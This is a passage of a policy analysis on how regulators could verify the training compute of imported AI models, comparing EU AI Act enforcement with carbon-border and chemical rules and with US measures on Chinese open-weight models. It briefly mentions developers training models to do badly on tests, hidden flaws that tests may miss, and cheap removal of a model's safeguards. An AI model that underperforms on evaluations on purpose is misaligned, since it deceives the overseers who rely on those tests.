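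The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission therefore clearly regards foreign developers as within its reach. It asked the companies how they secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

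OpenAI and Anthropic have had the most attention. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May. By mid-October, the AI Office had asked both companies for information about the summer's hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked them for more in November, including how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected.

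None of these accounts mentions a fine or a withdrawal, and none describes action against a company that became a provider because the original developer had excluded the EU. Four months is a short time for either. The AI Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

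The threat of losing the European market should matter to a company that earns a lot there. It is weaker against a developer that only publishes model weights, and it works only if the Commission knows which models are above the threshold. Uuk summarises an open letter from three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the amount of compute.

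## What an imported model file reveals about its training

An inspector who doubts a bicycle importer's figures can cut up a grip and measure the plasticiser in it, but a regulator who doubts a developer's compute figure cannot measure the computation in a model file. The computation took place in a data centre abroad, and the file does not contain it. In GovAI's *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler cite companies that supply the computers as an example of outsiders who could check the figure. A European company that downloads a foreign model usually has only the weights, regardless of who is legally responsible for the model.

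### Estimating compute from the file

Two numbers largely determine how much computation it takes to train a language model. One is the number of parameters, the learned values stored in the weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

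training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model of the same size would exceed the threshold if it were trained on more than about 23.8 trillion tokens.

The formula works well when both numbers are known. Erben, Negele and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a 2025 study, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

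An importer can count a model's parameters, because the file must contain them for the model to run. Stored at two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. But training changes the values of the parameters without adding new ones, so the file is the same size whether the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens or 30 trillion, and nothing in it records how many were used.

Examples in the European Commission's guidelines show that a model's size can be a misleading guide to the compute used to train it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one less than a sixth of its size took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. Knowing the training data may not be enough either, because developers can train on the same data repeatedly. The developer of a third model went through 61 billion tokens of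 text 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

An importer can still use a model's size to screen it roughly. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most in the Commission's examples, needs about 46 billion parameters to reach the threshold. A dense model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion tokens. The importer can therefore be fairly confident that a small dense model is below the threshold, provided the developer trained it in the ordinary way.

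A model file preserves only one of the two numbers that an importer needs, so it falls somewhere between the imported polymer, which still contains its monomer units, and substance B, which may contain no trace of A. Unlike B, however, the file carries the main hazard, the capabilities that the compute threshold is meant to detect.

### Training that the formula misses

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters count in the formula. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but an importer who counted every parameter would get 7.2 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold. Importers can avoid this mistake because the configuration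 files needed to run the model normally show how many parameters are active.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, is harder to account for because making the attempts also takes computation. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so an estimate based on the learning alone would miss more than 99% of the total. The imbalance has been smaller for language models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, but most developers do not publish this share.

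Developers also train models on text that other models have written. If that text is not public, the guidelines require the provider to count the computation used to generate it, even for text the provider then discarded. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers with a model of the same size as the new one and trains on the best ten. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training on it takes six, so generation takes 200 units and training takes 60. The formula would count only the 60. If the developer had used published answers instead, the guidelines would not count the 200 units, because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Two model files could therefore look alike even though the guidelines attribute different amounts of compute to them.

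In distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for developers needing up to about ten times less compute when they reuse an existing model.

### Checking a developer's figures

An importer could ask the developer for its training records, which would include the number of tokens and the details needed for a second estimate based on hardware. This estimate multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the training time. For example, 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would need about three months to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If the records showed that the chips had run for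 five months, the total would be just over 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to explain what the additional computation was for.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, though the Commission lets providers choose their method. Comparing the two can expose only large errors. Across 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and other research found that they can differ by a factor of two. The study suggests treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore declare 9 × 10^24, an understatement by a factor of only 1.7, and escape the heavier duties without raising suspicion.

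Both estimates also rely on information from the developer. Electricity use could provide a third estimate, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents cannot reliably detect fraud. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to detect it reliably.

Cloud companies are a more independent source if the developer rented its computers. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. This works less well if the developer spread the run across several cloud companies, or if it belongs to the same group as its cloud company. The EU would also have trouble demanding the records, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The study therefore considers a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof.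 An importer could require the same data in its purchase contract, but someone who downloads a free model has no purchase contract.

The third kind of evidence, a capability test, needs no cooperation from the developer. Language models trained with more compute are generally better at predicting text, and this improvement roughly tracks their average performance across many tasks. A regulator could therefore estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, and investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute declared.

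However, a single test score can be a misleading guide to training compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Someone estimating compute from the second score would greatly overestimate it. Developers can also train a model to do badly on tests. And as training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given score steadily falls, so the conversion from scores to compute has to be updated.

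Overestimating the compute used to train a surprisingly capable model may not be much of a mistake for safety purposes, because regulators use compute only as a stand-in for capability. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, it matters little whether training took 8 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute is most useful before there is a model to test, but an importer of finished weights already has one.

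### Finding training runs that nobody declared

A developer could also disclose nothing. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who use a lot of computing power, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map the world's large computing clusters from company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data.

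A map of clusters would show who could train a large model, but not who had done so. In July 2024 the AI company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% of their maximum speed could perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in about three days. With 2,000 such chips, the same run would take about five months, and the study puts its cost at roughly $7 million. Many companies can afford that, so a map would have to be very detailed to include them all.

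Employees may know about training runs that outsiders would miss, and the AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to them. But staff outside the EU may doubt how much an EU law can protect them from their employer. Chips that securely logged their own activity would give stronger assurance, but the technology was not ready in 2025 and would need the cooperation of governments and chipmakers around the world.

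### The carbon border charge

The EU already regulates another quantity that inspectors cannot find in an imported product, the carbon dioxide emitted in making it. Steelworks in the EU need permits for their emissions, while many foreign competitors pay little or nothing, which gives companies a reason to produce steel elsewhere. The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) places a similar cost on imports. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), it covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. A steel beam does not contain the carbon dioxide emitted in making it, so no laboratory can measure these "embedded emissions" at the border.

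The charge has applied to imports since January 2026. By 30 September each year, importers must declare the emissions embedded in the previous year's goods and surrender certificates to cover them, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. The first certificates go on sale in 2027. These rules are in the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which amended the original law.

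#### Actual and default values

The importer can declare the actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026) says that these verifiers examine emissions reports from plants outside the EU. The EU therefore obtains evidence from foreign factories by making that evidence useful to companies that want to sell in Europe.

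An importer without verified figures must use default values, which the Commission sets for each product and country. *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme*, on the Norwegian EU-law site Europalov, reproduces the reasoning behind them. The values are set high because importers with high-emission suppliers would otherwise use them to pay less. They include a mark-up to cover plants that emit more than their country's average. If an importer cannot say where an input came from, the Commission applies the value for the country with the highest emissions for that input, so that importers do not gain by claiming not to know its origin.

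For steel, the mark-up on default emissions values is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel with a default value of two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. Using the default value, it would declare 2,200 tonnes of emissions in 2026 and 2,600 in 2028. If the steelworks emitted only 1.6 tonnes per tonne of steel and a verifier confirmed this, the company could declare 1,600 tonnes in either year.

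Collecting and verifying data also costs money, so using the default can be cheaper for small quantities. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the climate think tank Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that this may be true for suppliers exporting less than 550 tonnes of flat steel in 2026. Small suppliers can therefore use the default values to comply without an audit, while larger ones have a reason to provide evidence.

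#### A threshold based on coverage

Companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement in a year are exempt. Once a company passes 50 tonnes, all its imports that year count, including the first 50. Customs officers who learn that an unauthorised importer has passed the limit must block any more imports by that company until it is authorised or the year ends.

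Like REACH's one-tonne threshold, this one applies to each importer separately, but the European Parliament and Council chose it to keep at least 99% of embedded emissions within the scheme. Each year the Commission has to check whether trade patterns have changed, and adjust the threshold if the figure needed to meet that target has moved by more than 15 tonnes. REACH has no target for the share of a substance that registration should cover.

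#### Gaps in the charge

CBAM has a gap like the one in the bicycle grip example. An importer pays the carbon charge on sheet steel but not on a washing machine made from the same steel. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, compared the scheme to a good cheese "with some holes in it" (Bloomberg, *EU Toughens Carbon Border Tax Ahead of January Rollout*, 2025). The Council and the Parliament have provisionally agreed to add 417 products made from the covered materials, starting in January 2028, but they still have to adopt the change (Silva, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, 2026).

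Foreign producers can also send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder estimates that charges on Chinese goods would reach €1,385 million a year by 2034 if the goods had average Chinese emissions, but only €303 million if China exported its lowest-carbon products to the EU. Total emissions might hardly change. A developer that keeps its largest model at home and sells Europeans a smaller one does something similar, but this undermines AI rules less, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is released, while a weaker model may pose less risk to its European users.

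### A default value for an undocumented model

No AI law assigns a default training compute to a model whose developer provides no records. The Commission's guidelines come close, since they give companies that modify a model a substitute for an unknown figure. A fuller default could combine the number of active parameters, which the importer can count, with a deliberately high assumption about the number of training tokens. The table shows the results for dense models, using the 36 trillion tokens from the Commission's examples and the 30% mark-up for steel. Both numbers are only illustrations.

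| Parameters | Compute at 36 trillion tokens | With a 30% mark-up | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 40 billion | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, because of the mark-up |
| 70 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

A developer that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens could then produce its records to show that the model was below the threshold. Importers of small models would need no records.

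Default values would be harder to use for compute than for steel. An error in a steel default only changes the amount owed, as with the American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, but an error in a compute default could change whether a whole set of legal obligations applies. Steel exporters also have a reason to supply their records, because they want to keep selling to Europe. A developer that gives its model away may have no such reason, which would leave the importer with the presumption.

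The assumptions would also go out of date quickly. The Commission has until December 2027 to revise its carbon values, two years after setting them. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024. A 30% mark-up would also be too small for developers who relied heavily on generated text. In the earlier example, where the developer kept ten answers out of 100, the true total for that stage was more than four times what the formula gave. A default based on size would therefore need a second test, which would count a model as above the threshold if it performed as well as models known to be above it.

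Verification is also difficult because a training run happens only once. A verifier can visit a working steelworks and read its meters, but one who arrives after a model's release will find the chips being used for other work. The evidence would have to come from records made during training, perhaps before the developer had any plans to sell in Europe.

### Copies, borders and the number of imports

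Weights also move differently from goods. A company that wants to sell 300,000 bicycles in the EU has to ship 300,000 pairs of grips through customs, where officers may open a container. The 140-gigabyte model file doesn't go through customs, and it downloads in about 20 minutes at one gigabit per second. Anyone can then copy it almost for free, so a single import can supply every user in Europe.

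An exemption for small importers, like CBAM's 50-tonne threshold, would therefore make little sense for model weights. A company that imports 40 tonnes of steel adds 40 tonnes to the European market, but a one-person company that downloads a model brings in all of its capabilities and can pass them on to everyone else. After that, stopping later imports would not help much.

A threshold based on training compute also avoids a weakness of chemical thresholds, which miss a substance split among many small importers. The full amount of compute used to train a model counts for every copy, however many companies import it. Exact copies behave alike under the same conditions, so one thorough test of a file holds for all of them, whereas a laboratory that tests one grip cannot be sure about a grip from another factory. Regulators can recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint, a short code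 calculated from the file's contents, but even a trivial change to the weights produces a different code.

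## Proposals to condition market access on how a model was trained

A finished model file does not show how much computation went into it, so several proposals base their rules on something easier to identify, such as the country that oversees the developer, the company that runs the model, or the computers used for training. How well each would work depends partly on where companies train their models and why.

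### Why companies train abroad

The best-documented cases are Chinese companies training in Southeast Asia. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, names Alibaba and ByteDance, citing two people with direct knowledge. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The companies usually lease data centres that non-Chinese firms own and run. This complies with US export controls because President Trump scrapped a Biden-era rule designed to stop it.

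*Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Chinese engineers carrying hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres to use these chips. Other companies have reasons to train in China. DeepSeek does so, and it built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips there before the export bans took effect. Chinese companies also cannot move private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for local clients there.

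The export controls therefore also have gaps. An executive at a Chinese data centre company told Asia Times that the controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that they rely on someone being able to stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but provide no way to do so.

The reports on Alibaba and ByteDance give chips as the reason for training abroad. Electricity could be another reason. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* suggests that a developer who cannot get ten gigawatts in one place might get two gigawatts in each of five, though that essay is about spreading training across sites rather than moving it abroad.

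There seems to be no documented case of a company moving training to another country to avoid a compute threshold. This is weak evidence about what companies would do under stricter rules, because so far they have had little to gain from moving. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's exempts models trained elsewhere, and the duties they trigger matter much less to a developer than access to the best chips. A country that banned large training runs would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

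### Chinese models in American companies

The evidence on imports of finished weights is better. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.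 The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

The committees chose these companies, so the figures do not show how common such models are in American business. There seem to be no comparable figures for Europe. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so their use of the models would not appear in spending records, whereas a bicycle importer has an invoice for its grips.

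A model's origin can also be ambiguous. Alibaba trains some models in Southeast Asia, so a Qwen model used in San Francisco may have been trained in Malaysia by a Chinese company on chips designed in California. A rule based on the place of training and a rule based on the developer's nationality could treat this model differently.

### Certifying countries

Before any compute threshold was law, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries.

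As an example of a standard, the proposal would require licences for three things:

- Models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP.
- Companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute.
- Data centres above a set size, such as 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computers to unlicensed companies.

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer would need a licence. Under the example figures, however, a data centre with 500 Nvidia H100 chips would be half the size that needs a licence, yet it could perform 10^24 operations in about two months at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but no licensed data centre would report it.

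The main advantage of certification is that a regulator can check the training while it is happening. Under the proposal, developers would send their plans to their own regulator in advance, and the regulator could check that the project ran on the declared hardware. An importing country could then rely on the certificate instead of trying to reconstruct the training from the weights.

Aviation and shipping already condition access in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar airlines from countries that do not. Ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short of maritime standards. Trager and colleagues also cite research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

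To make enforcement more reliable, the proposal suggests certifying only countries that have written the import and export bans into their own laws. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to someone else. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and a government would have to change the rules to avoid imposing it. The proposal acknowledges that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that it could weaken for everyone if one important market left.

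This approach resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures against countries outside the treaty and shares some of their difficulties. A ban on uncertified models and products that run them would be like the ban on refrigerators containing CFCs. A ban on everything made with the help of an uncertified model would be more like the treaty members' abandoned plan to extend the trade measures to circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. A car designed with an uncertified model might carry no trace of it. Even the narrower ban would be hard to enforce for downloads, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

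A bigger obstacle is that powerful countries disagree about AI. The main CFC producers eventually had a common interest in phasing out the chemicals, but the United States and China each worry that inspections would reveal their companies' secrets to a rival. If the organisation left out either country, its members would lose access to many of the best models. If it certified both to avoid this, the certificate might not mean much.

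Certification would also apply to a whole country rather than to individual companies. A careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its country were uncertified, and a careless developer in a certified country could keep selling until its own regulator caught it. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a certified country could still train large models outside the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security are common in existing AI laws too.

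### National bans and procurement limits

A government can also act alone by refusing to buy models from certain countries or companies. The United States has adopted one procurement ban and is considering several other measures, but it has no blanket ban on Chinese models.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies | Ordered in July, made public in October | Security |
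| Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure | Recommended by the two House committees in November | Security and less dependence on China |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration | Less dependence on China |
| Promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Bill advancing in Congress in September | Competition |
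| Let the government block unsafe models | Senate draft in September | Safety |

*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek order also covers products other companies have built with DeepSeek. As in the EU Court's ruling on bicycle parts, the model remains subject to the rule when it is built into a larger product. But private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes. Wider measures had not followed by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models.

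Like a REACH restriction, a procurement ban applies to the product itself, in any quantity. But the phthalate limit is the same for a grip from Portugal as for one from Taiwan, whereas the DeepSeek order depends on who made the model. Two models with the same abilities and flaws can therefore be treated differently. The Senate draft is closer to a true restriction because it is based on a model's safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which could include the compute thresholds in California and New York.

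#### Security, trade and safety

The best argument for acting early is the expense of removing a technology once companies depend on it. The House committees cite the $5 billion programme to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American telephone networks. But their own evidence suggests that AI models are often easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

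The security argument depends on how a company uses the model. The DeepSeek order cites the risk that Chinese authorities could obtain American data from servers in China. That risk is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but the committees accept that running a downloaded model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. A downloaded model could still have hidden flaws or biases, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss them.

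The committees also make a safety argument. They report that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees also describe attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

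These are serious risks, but a procurement ban would do little about them, because attackers can get the models without a government contract. The risks also don't depend on the country a model comes from. The committees want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, and if those were as capable as Zhipu's, people could remove their safeguards too.

Some security proposals would make the place of training matter more. In the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, the chairman calls for training all frontier models in the United States, because the weights are the most sensitive part of an AI system. This could help protect American weights from theft, but it would not make the models safer to use.

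#### Copying American models

The committees also object to how some Chinese developers train their models. Citing federal investigations, they say major developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of those models' abilities. China has dismissed these claims. A ban on models trained this way would depend directly on the training process, as a compute threshold does, but the evidence would be easier to obtain because the American companies have records of the suspicious accounts. The developer or its cloud company normally holds the records of training compute. It could still be hard to prove that a particular model learned from those answers.

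#### Competition, research and retaliation

A broad ban would also hurt American companies and researchers. The committees themselves found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. Without these models, a company like Airbnb would have to pay more or use a weaker model, and American developers would face less pressure to lower their prices. Researchers would lose models they can modify and examine internally, which they cannot do with a model available only through an API.

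Supporters of the ban reply that the low prices do not result from fair competition. The committees say that state funds and subsidised computing power are helping Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a security expert, Mark Montgomery, who thinks China is using state money to kill competition. If that is true, it could justify a trade measure, but it would not show whether a model is dangerous.

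China could retaliate. Its foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by promising to protect the rights of Chinese companies. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. Chan does not present the proposal as a response to the order, but it shows that China could itself cut off access to new models. Companies could still keep the weights they had already downloaded.

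Recent American export controls also show how disruptive border rules for models can be. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a developer that received government letters restricting foreigners' access to two of its models. The developer could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July 2026.

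### Duties for companies that run the models

A government could place legal obligations on deployers, the companies that use a model in their products, instead of banning the model. This is the closest equivalent to REACH's importer liability, because it gives the authorities a local company to hold responsible. The EU already places such obligations on deployers when a model's developer has excluded the European market.

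American proposals are much less demanding. The Treasury and the White House have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or China. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This list resembles the REACH duty to tell customers about an SVHC in an article.

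Disclosure is easy when a company chose the model itself. Airbnb knows that it runs Qwen and can disclose this without Alibaba's training records. Disclosure is harder when the model is inside another company's product, as with Composer 2. A customer who bought Cursor had no easy way to know that it included a model from Moonshot AI, just as a bicycle importer may not know what chemicals are in the grips. A bill of materials would help only if every company in the supply chain passed the information on.

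Lawmakers would also have to decide how much use triggers the duty. DoorDash's count of 25 model families left out any that cost less than $5,000 to run. Without a minimum, the duty could cover every model that an engineer or university researcher downloaded and used briefly.

The current proposals would do little for safety. A notice that a product uses Qwen identifies the developer, but not how much compute went into the model or how it performed in tests. Customers might avoid a harmless Chinese model and choose a riskier one from another country. Disclosing the exact version of any highly capable model, whatever its origin, along with independent test results would be more useful for safety. Every company using that version unchanged could share the same results.

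### Duties for companies that rent out computers

Other proposals apply to the data centres where developers train models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes the companies that own these data centres as intermediaries in AI regulation. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required these companies to verify the identity of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model above the threshold.

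Hyperdimensional points out that a developer could stay below such a threshold by splitting a training run among data centres. If it divided a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four companies, each would see only 2.5 × 10^25. In 2024 it was unclear whether splitting a run would work at this scale, particularly across data centres with different owners. Trager and colleagues suggest that the regulator could look for split projects if every data centre reported large training runs to it.

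These duties apply only where the data centre is. An American rule would not cover Alibaba's lease in Malaysia unless the United States made compliance a condition for exporting the chips. Renting out computers has no exact equivalent in REACH, which puts duties on whoever makes, imports or uses a substance, not on the owner of the factory building.

### Treaty limits on training

If every country applied the same limit to training, developers would gain nothing by moving. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which development would require strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, their security and how each company is run, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

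The closest remedy in chemicals regulation is the EU's HFC quota for filled equipment, which also removes the advantage of filling the equipment abroad. But the quota limits the total amount of gas, while the treaty threshold would apply to each model separately, so a country could allow any number of models just below it.

A treaty could also cover models that never cross a border. A developer that kept its largest model for its own staff, or used it only to train a smaller one for sale, would still need oversight. Import rules miss such models, even though an accident or attack involving one could harm people in other countries.

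Countries outside the treaty could still attract developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on exporting CFCs to countries that had not joined it.

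Withholding chips could work because few companies can make the most advanced ones. But the leases in Southeast Asia show that withholding chips from a country does not stop its companies from using them elsewhere. Members would also have to control who rented the chips on their territory. Countries that expected to fall behind might refuse to join, or develop their own chips faster, as China is already doing.

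All of these limits also depend on training compute remaining a useful measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it is becoming a poor one. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models also perform better when given more time on a question, which adds nothing to their training compute. A treaty would be slow to adjust because its members would have to agree on each change.

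Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to count a new model if its architecture was designed by a larger model already above the threshold. The new model might need far less compute as a result. Distillation raises a similar problem.

They would instead regulate large developers as companies, for example once their annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. A developer could not escape this by moving one training run, splitting it up or selling only a smaller model. But they wrote mainly about American companies, and a government would find it harder to check a foreign developer's worldwide spending. If that developer only gave its weights away, it might have no local office or accounts to inspect.
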